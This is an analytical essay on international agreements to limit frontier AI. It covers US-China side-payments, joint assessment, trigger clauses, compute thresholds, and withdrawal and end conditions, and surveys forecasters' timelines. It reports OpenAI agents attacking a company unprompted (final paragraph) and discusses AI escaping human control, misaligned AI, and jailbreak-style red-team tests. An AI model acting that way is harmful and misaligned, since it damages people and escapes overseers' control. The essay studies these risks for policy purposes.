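Anton Leicht uses the same American rule, known as the diffusion framework, to judge what other governments believed about AI. It sorted countries into three tiers, and only the first could import unlimited numbers of the best American AI chips. India was in the second tier, and EU members were split between the first and second. Leicht thinks governments that understood what AI would mean for their security and economies would have responded with threats, counter-offers and top-level meetings. He saw nothing like that, and concluded that their diplomats were "not remotely aware" of what was happening in AI.

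Governments may also have stayed silent because the Biden administration issued the rule in its last days, and they could reasonably wait to see whether Trump would keep it. His administration withdrew it in May 2025. Their silence is still some evidence of low concern, because a country that expected AI to decide its future would hardly have relied on Trump to withdraw the rule.

By late 2026, several governments were paying more attention to AI. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Qatar among the signers of a declaration on AI supply chains. Leicht had named India and Qatar among the countries whose governments knew too little about AI to help negotiate an agreement. The signers promised to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. This shows that they now see chips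 as strategic, but not that they expect superintelligence, since a country can want a reliable supply of chips without expecting it.

Leicht doubts that middle powers could lead a treaty effort, since they know less about AI than the states they would want to restrain, and Washington and Beijing might see the effort as an attempt to catch up. Their beliefs about timelines still matter for enforcement, because a limit on chips would need the help of countries that are part of the supply chain or host large data centres. Any of these countries that expected AGI late would weigh the lost business much as state B does.

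### Whether concern in one country is enough

Guest thought that a risk awareness moment in either the United States or China would probably be enough for an agreement between them, although an agreement would be much easier to reach if both were alarmed. If only one were worried, it could offer the other side-payments, meaning concessions on other issues in return for signing. A government might also join to gain an advantage over rivals or to avoid being outside an international consensus.

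For China, a payment would probably involve easing trade restrictions. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that export controls and the "entity list", an American blacklist that restricts sales to named foreign organisations, had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance. The most requested goodwill gesture was to take Chinese organisations off the list. People at the conference said this would require little of Washington and be highly symbolic for Beijing. It is close to the ideal payment in the example because it would reveal little about Washington's forecast.

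Selling advanced chips would be a worse concession, since it would help China build the AI systems it had promised not to build. Removing a company from the list carries some of the same risk if the company makes chips or trains models. Washington isn't offering either now. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would be content to sell none, though he admitted that China would then make its own.

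One state may not stay more worried than the other for long. Guest was about 70% confident that if American policy elites had a risk awareness moment, their Chinese counterparts would have one within a year. He expected highly visible accidents and publications to alarm people in both countries, and each side to learn from the other's reaction. But he noted that culture and bureaucracy could make them react differently to the same event, and that worried officials might hide their concern to avoid starting a race.

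The Chinese statements of September and November fit Guest's expectation, because they came soon after the Hugging Face attack and the American calls for a slowdown. But we can't use them to test his estimate, because it isn't clear that American policy elites have had their risk awareness moment.

If Guest is right, the United States would usually have less than a year after its elites became alarmed to secure China's promise with small side-payments, but he expected a strict agreement to take four years. Side-payments could still help leaders reach a quick promise, but by the time inspectors were ready, China would probably have its own reasons either to want the agreement or to race.

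### Whether shared evidence would help

Governments could try to bring their forecasts closer together through joint scientific assessment. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, summarises research on advanced AI without recommending policies. Experts nominated by 30 countries, including the United States and China, advised on its first full edition, published in January 2025. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a 40-member scientific panel with a similar task.

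Assessments like these help when a government suspects that a forecast is a tactic, because it can ask its own scientists whether the evidence is real. They are less likely to produce a common forecast. The first edition of the Bengio report left open whether progress in the coming years would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, which was probably a fair summary of what experts knew.

Even strong shared evidence can leave states with very different forecasts. Suppose two states see a result that would be ten times as likely if superintelligence were near as it would be otherwise. State A's estimate of the chance that superintelligence is near rises from 50% to 91%, and state B's rises from 5% to 34%, so the gap between them grows from 45 percentage points to about 56. But 34% is well above the 18% at which B would accept the joint limit. The two states don't have to agree on a forecast, as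 long as B becomes worried enough to sign. Governments likewise signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole.

At 34%, however, B would also find a crash programme worthwhile, and would no longer accept 30 units in return for its promise. Joint assessment works best if B already has a serious offer of an agreement when the evidence arrives, so that it has an alternative to racing.

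Shared test results would also address the disagreement that arises because American developers see new capabilities first. Qian told Mint that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things than people at Chinese ones. If Chinese models are six or seven months behind, Chinese officials who judge by their own models will underestimate what already exists, and in a fast takeoff they would find out too late.

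With the shared testing methods that Bessent expects, China could test its own models and any American model it can use, without trusting American claims. But it couldn't test models that American companies haven't released, and those would tell it most about the near future. Trump opposes that kind of access, telling reporters in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The two sides could instead tell each other only whether a model had exceeded an agreed danger level. That would reveal less about how the model worked, but China would have to trust the American answer.

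Talks between experts are the easiest of these remedies to arrange. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic first goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Guest also wanted technical experts in different countries to reach a better-informed consensus on misalignment. He thought the main dangers of this were drawing attention to how important transformative AI could be and spreading knowledge of how to build it. Either could encourage a race, but he believed the dangers were manageable.

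Experts could also clear up disagreements that are only about words. If an American asks a Chinese scientist when AGI will arrive, the scientist may count physical work as part of AGI, so the answer may depend on when robots will be able to work in a kitchen. If experts in both countries were instead asked when software will be able to do most AI research without people, the two governments could compare their estimates.

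## Agreements designed for uncertain timelines

Even if American and Chinese experts compared their estimates honestly, they might conclude only that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. Governments would then have to choose rules without knowing whether they had two years or twenty. They could still look for agreements that would do some good if dangerous AI arrived soon, without being much of a burden if it took decades.

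### Preparing texts and inspections in advance

Of the steps governments could take, preparation depends least on a forecast of AI timelines. Leicht, who expects agreements to follow crises, wants experts to keep workable proposals "in the drawer". He thinks most existing proposals would be useless in a crisis because they assume years of institution-building first. He favors proposals that are narrow, quick to adopt and written in the language of the officials who would use them, whether they work on security or employment. Each would have separable parts, so that leaders at a late-night summit could adopt one without the others. He would rather have people draft short responses to many possible triggers than perfect a single design.

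Of the preparatory measures Guest compared in 2023, he was most enthusiastic about developing and testing ways to monitor how developers use computing power, such as devices on chips and rules requiring sellers to identify their customers. He thought an agreement on training would need these. He also suggested that countries build trust by making and keeping promises where less is at stake, for example on autonomous weapons. The understanding on military AI that AsiaOne reported after the Shenzhen summit is roughly that kind of promise, but it can build trust only if each side can see that the other is keeping it.

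Working inspection methods might also make governments more willing to negotiate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that effective verification could help bring about agreements, as it has before. Many of the methods it surveys are not comprehensive alone but could work in combination. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of catching a hidden project, at least one would catch it about 78% of the time.

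Some of this work gets harder if governments delay it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists measures to start now, including tracking AI chips, testing inspection methods with satellite data, and not building covert data centres. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, more than 90% of the chips that will exist in two years have not been made yet. A government that starts recording sales today will know who bought most of those chips, without having to reconstruct the information later from old invoices.

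### How much time preparation could save

The table shows how preparation could change the chance that states sign an agreement in time if they negotiate seriously. It uses Guest's median of four years and the same relative spread around it. The results are calculated from his estimates and are not his own forecasts.

| Median negotiating time | Two-year window | Three-year window | Five-year window |
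|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years (Guest's estimate) | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| 3.5 years | 9% | 36% | 80% |
| 3 years | 17% | 50% | 89% |
| 2 years | 50% | 83% | 99% |

If preparation halved the median to two years, the chance of signing within a three-year window would rise from about 25% to about 83%, and within a two-year window from about 5% to 50%. Preparation would matter much less for very short or very long windows, because the chance would still be only 5% with a one-year window and was already 95% with an eight-year window.

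Keeping the same relative spread means assuming that preparation halves slow negotiations as well as fast ones, so an eight-year negotiation would take four. That is doubtful, because the slowest talks are probably slow for political reasons that a better draft can't remove. Suppose a third of the four-year median is spent on drafting and technical questions, and the rest on bargaining over what each side gives up. Even if preparation eliminated that entire third, the median would fall only to two years and eight months, and the chance of finishing within three years would be about 61%. Guest expected advance work to save only a little time, and his four-year estimate already allows for it, so the table counts part of the saving twice.

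The prepared text may also be for the wrong crisis. Leicht warns that if governments staff the talks with national security specialists and AI disrupts employment first, the governments will have to start over. If there is a 60% chance that one of the drafts fits the crisis, and a draft that doesn't fit saves no time, the chance for a three-year window falls from 83% to about 60%. Work on inspection methods is less likely to be wasted, because almost any limit on training would require counting chips.

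### Informal deals that a treaty later replaces

Leaders could also agree informally to hold back while their diplomats write the treaty. Such a stopgap suits a short timeline because it can take effect within days, and Guest thought it might last indefinitely.

Under an informal deal, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests from November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Within two months it had exploded the largest bomb ever built. It could do this so quickly only because it had prepared during the pause. The test ban came in 1963, nearly two years after the pause ended.

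A government could prepare in the same way during an informal pause on AI training, by buying chips, collecting data and planning the training run it would start the day the pause ended. The other side could resume and catch up if takeoff were slow, but in a fast takeoff the state that had prepared might gain a lead that nobody could close.

Informal deals are also less likely to hold the longer they have to last. If there is a 25% chance each year that one side abandons a pause, the pause has a 56% chance of lasting two years and a 32% chance of lasting four. Having a treaty text ready early therefore makes an informal pause more useful, because the pause doesn't have to last as long.

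### Agreements that start weak and get stronger

The Montreal Protocol owes much of its success to a clause that lets its parties tighten its limits. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every party six months later without new ratifications. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries are instead supposed to set themselves more ambitious targets every five years. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that only 57 of the agreement's 194 parties had submitted their new plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

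An AI agreement could tighten automatically. Suppose two states set a cap on training runs that restricts nobody at first but is due to fall tenfold in each of the next three years. If each cut needs both states' approval, and each state has an independent 80% chance of approving any given cut, the chance that all three go through is 26%. If each cut instead takes effect unless both states vote to stop it, the chance is 88%. However, a state that dislikes the cuts could still withdraw, and a government that anticipates them may not sign at all.

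An appendix to MIRI's draft treaty describes how states might work up to a halt in six stages. It calls this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial trust | American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification. |
| 2. Communication | Senior officials get secure channels. Each year the two governments confidentially disclose what their most consequential AI systems can do and where their data centres are. They also announce very large training runs in advance. |
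| 3. Negotiation | They negotiate the binding limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. Other countries make safety commitments. |
| 4. Agreement | The full treaty takes effect. |
| 5. Safety work | Researchers work on alignment, while governments prepare for economic disruption, misuse and concentrations of power. |
| 6. Superintelligence | The world puts the resulting solutions into practice and keeps its safety mechanisms running. |

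The two countries have carried out parts of the first two stages. The incident channel they agreed on in September, which CBS News reported, begins the communication stage. Chris McGuire thinks dialogue could help build confidence, according to VOA. But neither government has publicly promised to disclose its data centres or announce its training runs.

MIRI's scenario has no dates and doesn't oblige governments to move from one stage to the next. The easiest measures come first and the limit on training comes fourth, so if each of the first three stages took a year, the limit would not start for three years. That delay is acceptable if AI takes a decade to become dangerous, but not if it takes two years.

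A weak agreement might also take the place of a strong one, because leaders who have signed something can tell voters they have dealt with the problem. Suppose a strong agreement would prevent 50 units of harm and a weak one would prevent 2. Signing the weak one first is worthwhile unless it reduces the chance of a strong one by more than four percentage points. The case for signing is stronger if the contacts and inspectors the weak agreement creates make a strong one more likely.

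Weak agreements sometimes lead to stronger ones, but not always. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer mainly committed states to research, and the Montreal Protocol followed two and a half years later. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, by contrast, has not been amended in three decades. A weak agreement is more promising if it includes a date and a procedure for strengthening it, because supporters then don't have to win political attention again.

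### Limits that wait for a trigger

Governments could agree now on a limit that takes effect only if AI reaches a certain capability or causes a certain kind of incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for similar promises that companies already make about their own models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" and discusses which measurements could trigger a pause.

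Triggers could help states that disagree about timelines, because a government that expects superintelligence to come late will expect the limit never to apply. In the earlier example, state B put the chance of superintelligence at 5% and refused a limit that would cost it 9 units and save it only 2.5. If a perfect trigger imposed the limit only when superintelligence was near, the expected cost to B would fall to less than half a unit, and B would sign. B would still sign if the trigger also fired by mistake in a fifth of the cases where superintelligence wasn't near, but not if it did so in a quarter of them.

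Current tests of AI models are too unreliable to make good triggers. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, notes that small changes to a prompt's wording can significantly change the results, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. It also reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would first identify what evidence would persuade policymakers to pause development, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI, and then design tests based on that.

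Many test results will be ambiguous. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they couldn't rule out that it had crossed a danger threshold. A treaty would have to specify whether being unable to rule this out is enough to trigger the limit. If it is, there will be more false alarms and state B will be less willing to sign. If it isn't, developers will have a reason to test less thoroughly.

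The promised response must also be definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies on whether they had a clear policy of pausing development if their safeguards proved insufficient. No company scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less.

Triggers work worst in a fast takeoff. If governments set a trigger one year of progress below the danger level, they have a year to act at today's pace but only about five weeks if AI research is moving ten times as fast. If models are tested every six months, AI could pass both the trigger and the danger level between tests. Governments can set the trigger earlier, but then it is more likely to fire when there is no danger.

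An incident is harder to miss than a test result, but governments would have to decide which incidents count. In comments to VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished deliberate attacks using AI from accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. The second kind is better evidence of whether developers can control their systems, so it is a better reason to limit training. An incident trigger would also protect nobody if humans lost control in the first serious incident.

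### Limits with several levels

A limit can also depend on the size of a training run, which governments can check before the run starts. The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* start regulating at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and some add higher thresholds. Under one proposed treaty, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Other developers could keep training smaller models while governments kept the riskiest work in one place.

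Compute thresholds need frequent revision because algorithms keep improving. One proposal in the review would revise the threshold at least once a year, and another as often as every couple of months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a threshold becomes three times looser between annual revisions, but only about 20% looser between revisions two months apart. In a takeoff ten times as fast, it would become about six times looser in two months. Compute thresholds therefore work better when progress is slow.

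### When a limit should end

Most proposals to limit AI assume that the limit will end one day, but few explain how governments would decide when to lift it. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, examined this question in a July 2026 workshop paper. He assumed that China and the members of NATO had signed a cap on training compute like the one MIRI proposes, and that a few states with some ability to build frontier AI had not. In his scenario, the signatories can't switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

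Finke found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies what would have to be true for the whole treaty to end. They mostly deal with how a single state may leave. He therefore compared seven possible conditions for raising the cap, using four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the condition is met only when AI development has become safe enough, even if companies try to game it.
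- **Sovereignty:** a government has a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

He ranks the criteria in that order. Accuracy comes first because he assumes governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s but expect large economic gains from it, so they would lose a great deal by ending the limit too early or too late. He puts sovereignty next and warns that a government with too little freedom to leave is more likely to break the agreement.

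| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
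| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new organisation sets the conditions later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A lack of incidents is fairly easy to check, but a year without incidents under a cap is weak evidence that AI would be safe if the cap were lifted. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose. A global project would reduce racing between companies, but any state whose participation was essential could keep the cap in force by refusing to join.

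Progress in preparedness is the only condition Finke rates highly for accuracy, because it depends directly on whether people have become able to handle stronger AI. However, it is difficult to measure. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years, but might then disagree with the estimate. They could instead require solutions to specific technical problems, such as a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements.

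They could also require a model to resist attempts to make it produce harmful output. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for ending the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the signatories would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. The Vienna Convention began with research and left the limits for later, but Finke would start with the limit, which makes much more sense if AI might become dangerous soon.

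His plan is weak if the organisation fails, because the limit then expires on a fixed date, a condition he rates low for accuracy. Expiry also favours whichever government wants to resume. If the United States and China each had an independent 70% chance of wanting to keep the limit, they would agree to extend it only 49% of the time. MIRI's draft has no end date, and its two-member council can loosen the rules only by consensus, so with the same chances the limit would continue 91% of the time. The right to withdraw narrows this gap, since a government that badly wants to leave can do so under either plan.

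Under a fixed term, developers could also have data centres, chips and training plans ready for the day the limit expires. Finke suggests that preventing this might require tighter rules, which would be harder to enforce. If dangerous AI is further away than people feared, a five-year limit could expire before it was needed, and states would have to negotiate again.

### Leaving early

Finke would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

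The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal because it focuses more on the danger from the state that leaves. During that year, the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them, under supervision. After leaving, it would still face sabotage or military action if it tried to build superintelligence. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to withdrawal may not work. They suggest that worried governments could add stronger ones, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

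With a slow takeoff, Finke's four-month notice period would give the remaining parties time to restart their own projects, and they would lose little by falling a few months behind. If AI research were moving ten times as fast as today, a departing state could make more than three years' worth of progress, at today's pace, in its first four months outside the agreement. The other parties would have to decide before the notice period ended whether to race it or stop it.

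## Which forecasts each camp holds, and whether they decide its position

People's forecasts are a weaker guide to which agreements they support than we might expect, given that takeoff speed affects nearly every term of an agreement.

The table below collects public statements. The rows for Anthropic and OpenAI rely mostly on what their executives have said. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the heads of both companies had predicted AGI within five years. The table also includes two long-standing critics of the idea that language models will lead to AGI, Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made these statements, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. An empty cell means that no clear statement turned up.

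| Who | Timeline | Takeoff | International agreements | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Cites experts' medians of 2028 to 2033 for automated AI research | Perhaps only months or a few years | A halt led by the United States and China | November 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 | 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder (Lifland) | A verified slowdown that delays superintelligence to 2040 | 2025–26 |
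| Anthropic | AGI within five years (Amodei); 60% chance that AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028 (Clark) | Already drastically faster since about summer 2026 (Amodei) | Coordinated pacing, with rivals too where states can verify it, but no pause (Amodei) | 2025–26 |
| OpenAI | AGI within five years (Altman) | Slower if AGI comes early (2023); might one day be so fast that the world must pace it (2026) | Possible limits on the growth of training compute, and government insight into large runs (2023) | 2023–26 |
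| Aschenbrenner | AGI by 2027 is plausible | Superintelligence by 2030 | No treaty first; a national project, then terms for rivals | 2024 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades for AI to transform society | Limits outside the AI system slow its effects, even if it improves itself | Cooperation, but no nonproliferation | 2025–26 |
| LeCun | At least a decade to human-level AI, probably much more | Gradual, with no single breakthrough | | March 2024 |
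| Marcus | Offered to bet against AGI by 2029 | | A neutral global agency for AI | 2022–23 |
| Leicht | | | Preventive agreements are nearly impossible; prepare narrow, reactive ones | March 2025 |

MIRI, the AI Futures Project, Anthropic, OpenAI and Aschenbrenner all expect AGI within years, yet their positions range from favoring a global halt to favoring a race. People inside a company can also hold stronger views than its official position. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes.

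### General forecasts and their definitions

Larger groups of forecasters often give later dates than the companies do, but they were answering different questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It collected their answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July. The news site Cybernews put similar questions to 103 researchers in October, as Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare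 risc al AI* reports. Anyone can enter a prediction on the forecasting website Metaculus. The table also includes one individual, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who gives his own dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes an easier set of tests | August 2028 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | Between 2029 and 2031 |
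| Security practitioners, April–July 2026 | AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "general AI system", which also has to pass a robotics test | October 2032 |
| Alexander | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
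| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2098 |

Suppose an AI system in 2031 can do 90% of office jobs, but it costs ten times as much as a good employee and can't control a robot. It would meet Alexander's definition of AGI. It wouldn't meet the Forecasting Research Institute's, because it is too expensive, or AI Impacts', because people still do physical work better. Three forecasters who all foresaw this system could therefore have reported AGI dates decades apart if each used a different definition.

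The 2050 figure is also conditional. The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' conditional forecasts of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 become 20% and 60%, so the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from two separate questions. The definition isn't quite settled either, since a footnote to the same article describes the milestone as beating top human performance, a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

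The experts think AI could transform the world before AGI in this sense arrives. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as agriculture or the rise of humans did, well above the 20% they gave for AGI by 2039. It is therefore a misreading of the panel to cite 2050 as the date when AI becomes a serious matter for diplomats.

The panel may also be underestimating how fast AI is improving. In April, the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time took a person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

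Forecasts also depend on who answers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. AI Impacts probably has the opposite problem. Only 10% of the people it invited replied, and it thinks researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented because they now publish less. *Shrinking AGI timelines* also finds Metaculus' definition of AGI both too strict and too loose. The robotics requirement could delay the date until long after AI can do most remote jobs, but a model could pass the tests without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

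The forecast dates also keep getting earlier. AI Impacts' median for machines that beat people at every task was 2061 in its 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. A government that relied on the 2016 median would have expected to have 45 years, but eight years later the median implied only 18. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date for automating every occupation moved even further, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 a year later. It has since moved to 2098.

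Some famous dates are the forecaster's most likely year rather than the median. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still expect AGI to come after it, because the combined probability of all the later years can be more than half.

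### Cotra's claim

Given this confusion over definitions, dates for "AGI" may be a poor guide to what people disagree about, as Ajeya Cotra roughly argues in Planned Obsolescence. A decade ago, people who worried about AI and people who didn't gave very different dates. Now many sceptics also expect something they call AGI within a few years. Cotra suspects that they expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the world, so the old disagreement about timelines has become one about takeoff speed.

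She has her own measure of takeoff, the speed of progress in physical technology, and she thinks much of the dispute depends on it. If a six-month lead in AI gave a country a lead of centuries in weapons, that country could probably impose its will on everyone else. A misaligned AI with technology that advanced could probably kill everyone. A slowdown would be worth having even if it gave people only a year or two to absorb one century's worth of change before the next. None of this follows if AI only keeps science going at its old pace.

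Cotra presents the claim as a suspicion and gives no survey data for it. In an interview recorded in October 2025, which Wilbin summarises, she said that how much someone expects AI to speed up research is a good guide to how they see its risks. She also said that experts' estimates of AI's impact differ by a factor of 1,000.

The surveys give her some support. In the study by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 80% of the practitioners expected AGI-like systems by 2035, so they largely agreed about timing, but they agreed much less about what would follow. The median gap between AGI and superintelligence was five years, but twenty respondents said superintelligence would never follow. They disagreed even more about the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, with the middle half of estimates running from 15% to 75%. Different AGI dates can hardly explain a spread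 that wide. Different views of takeoff or of how easy AI is to control could explain it, but the study wasn't designed to separate the two.

In the Cybernews survey, 22% of the researchers said AGI already exists and only 6% said superintelligence does. At least 16% therefore think AGI has arrived without superintelligence immediately following. Because they believe AGI is already here, a forecast that it will arrive soon can't be why they support or oppose a treaty.

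### Changing one belief at a time

Nobody has run the test for a crux on the people in the first table, so the answers below are inferences from their writing.

The AI Futures Project's position depends on its timeline almost by definition. If it came to believe that superintelligence would arrive in 2040 even without its plan, it would no longer need to ask for a delay, though it might still want the transparency and the safety work.

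People who support a delay disagree about how long it should last. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter preferred a plan that buys more than 25 years. Another guessed that they disagreed with Kokotajlo because they thought alignment was "way harder" than he did. Kokotajlo replied to critics that a longer halt was a serious proposal and might even be better than his own plan. Their forecasts are similar enough for them to argue about the details of a treaty, but they disagree about how much work has to be done before it ends.

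MIRI's position seems to depend less on dates. Its draft doesn't rest on the expert medians it cites. A median of 2045 would weaken its case for acting this year but barely affect its case for an eventual halt, which depends on alignment remaining unsolved.

Aschenbrenner's position depends heavily on takeoff speed. If AI improved slowly, a lead of a few months wouldn't be decisive, and a national project would lose its main purpose. That would bring him closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, but it wouldn't make him support MIRI's treaty. He would move towards MIRI only if he became much more pessimistic about controlling superintelligence, or more optimistic about verifying China's compliance.

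Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their view would hold even if AI improved itself, so by their own account neither an early AGI nor a fast takeoff inside the laboratory would change it. They would have to change their minds about the obstacles outside the laboratory, which is a question about takeoff in Cotra's sense. Leicht's conclusion would probably hold even if progress were slower. Diplomats could then finish a bargain before it became outdated, but the United States would still see little that it needs from other countries.

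Whether someone treats AI as an emergency seems to depend on their forecasts. People who do treat it as one choose between a treaty and a race based on other beliefs, mainly about control and verification. Cotra's claim explains why Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with everyone who expects superintelligence soon after AGI, but not why Aschenbrenner and MIRI disagree with each other.

Comparing people's best guesses can also hide the disagreement that decides whether they should support an agreement. Suppose an agreement does 5 units of harm however takeoff goes, and prevents 50 units if takeoff is fast but none if it is slow. It is worth having if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 10%. Two people might both expect a slow takeoff, but if one puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 20% and the other at 5%, only the first should support the agreement.

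Alexander is close to this case. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them. That puts him nearer to Narayanan and Kapoor than most readers of *AI 2027* would guess. But he calls self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast, and says it could fizzle out or "go vertical".

A forecast can determine whether more delay is good or bad. Forethought estimated how valuable the future would be if AI doesn't take over, depending on when AI research becomes fully automated. The value was 30–50% higher for 2035 than for 2027, mainly because a rushed transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. It was also 55–90% higher for 2035 than for 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments, above all China's, would have more influence by then. Someone who accepted these figures and ignored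 the risk of AI takeover would welcome a delay from 2027 to 2035 but might oppose one from 2035 to 2045. However, Forethought describes its note as rough, and the note compares dates reached without deliberate delay. A treaty that also held China back would change the second comparison.

### People who break the pattern

Marcus is the clearest example of someone who expects a long timeline and supports a global body. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI wouldn't exist by 2029. In April 2023 he and the researcher Anka Reuel proposed an international agency for AI in The Economist. He also signed that spring's open letter for a six-month pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4. Much of his concern is about unreliable systems and disinformation, which don't require AGI. But an agency is a much weaker demand than a decades-long halt, which nobody in the table with a long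 timeline supports.

Aschenbrenner is an exception to the pattern in the other direction, since he expects a short timeline but has no faith in a treaty. Paul Christiano is an exception to Cotra's version of the pattern, because he has long expected gradual progress but thinks developers should probably slow down now.

People who have changed their forecasts are better evidence of whether forecasts decide policy positions than people who hold different forecasts, but there are few clear cases. Yoshua Bengio told the US Senate in July 2023 that he had moved his estimate for human-level AI from decades or even a century away to between a few years and a couple of decades. At the same hearing he asked for urgent national and international regulation. His policy view followed his forecast, as one would expect if it depended on his timeline.

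Dario Amodei's position also changed, but his AGI forecast hadn't moved enough to explain it. In a 2024 essay, he wanted democracies to gain military superiority through AI, and by early 2025 he was already predicting AGI within five years. By September 2026 he was asking for a slowdown. He gave as reasons that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked a company unprompted, so his case fits a crux about takeoff or control better than one about timelines.

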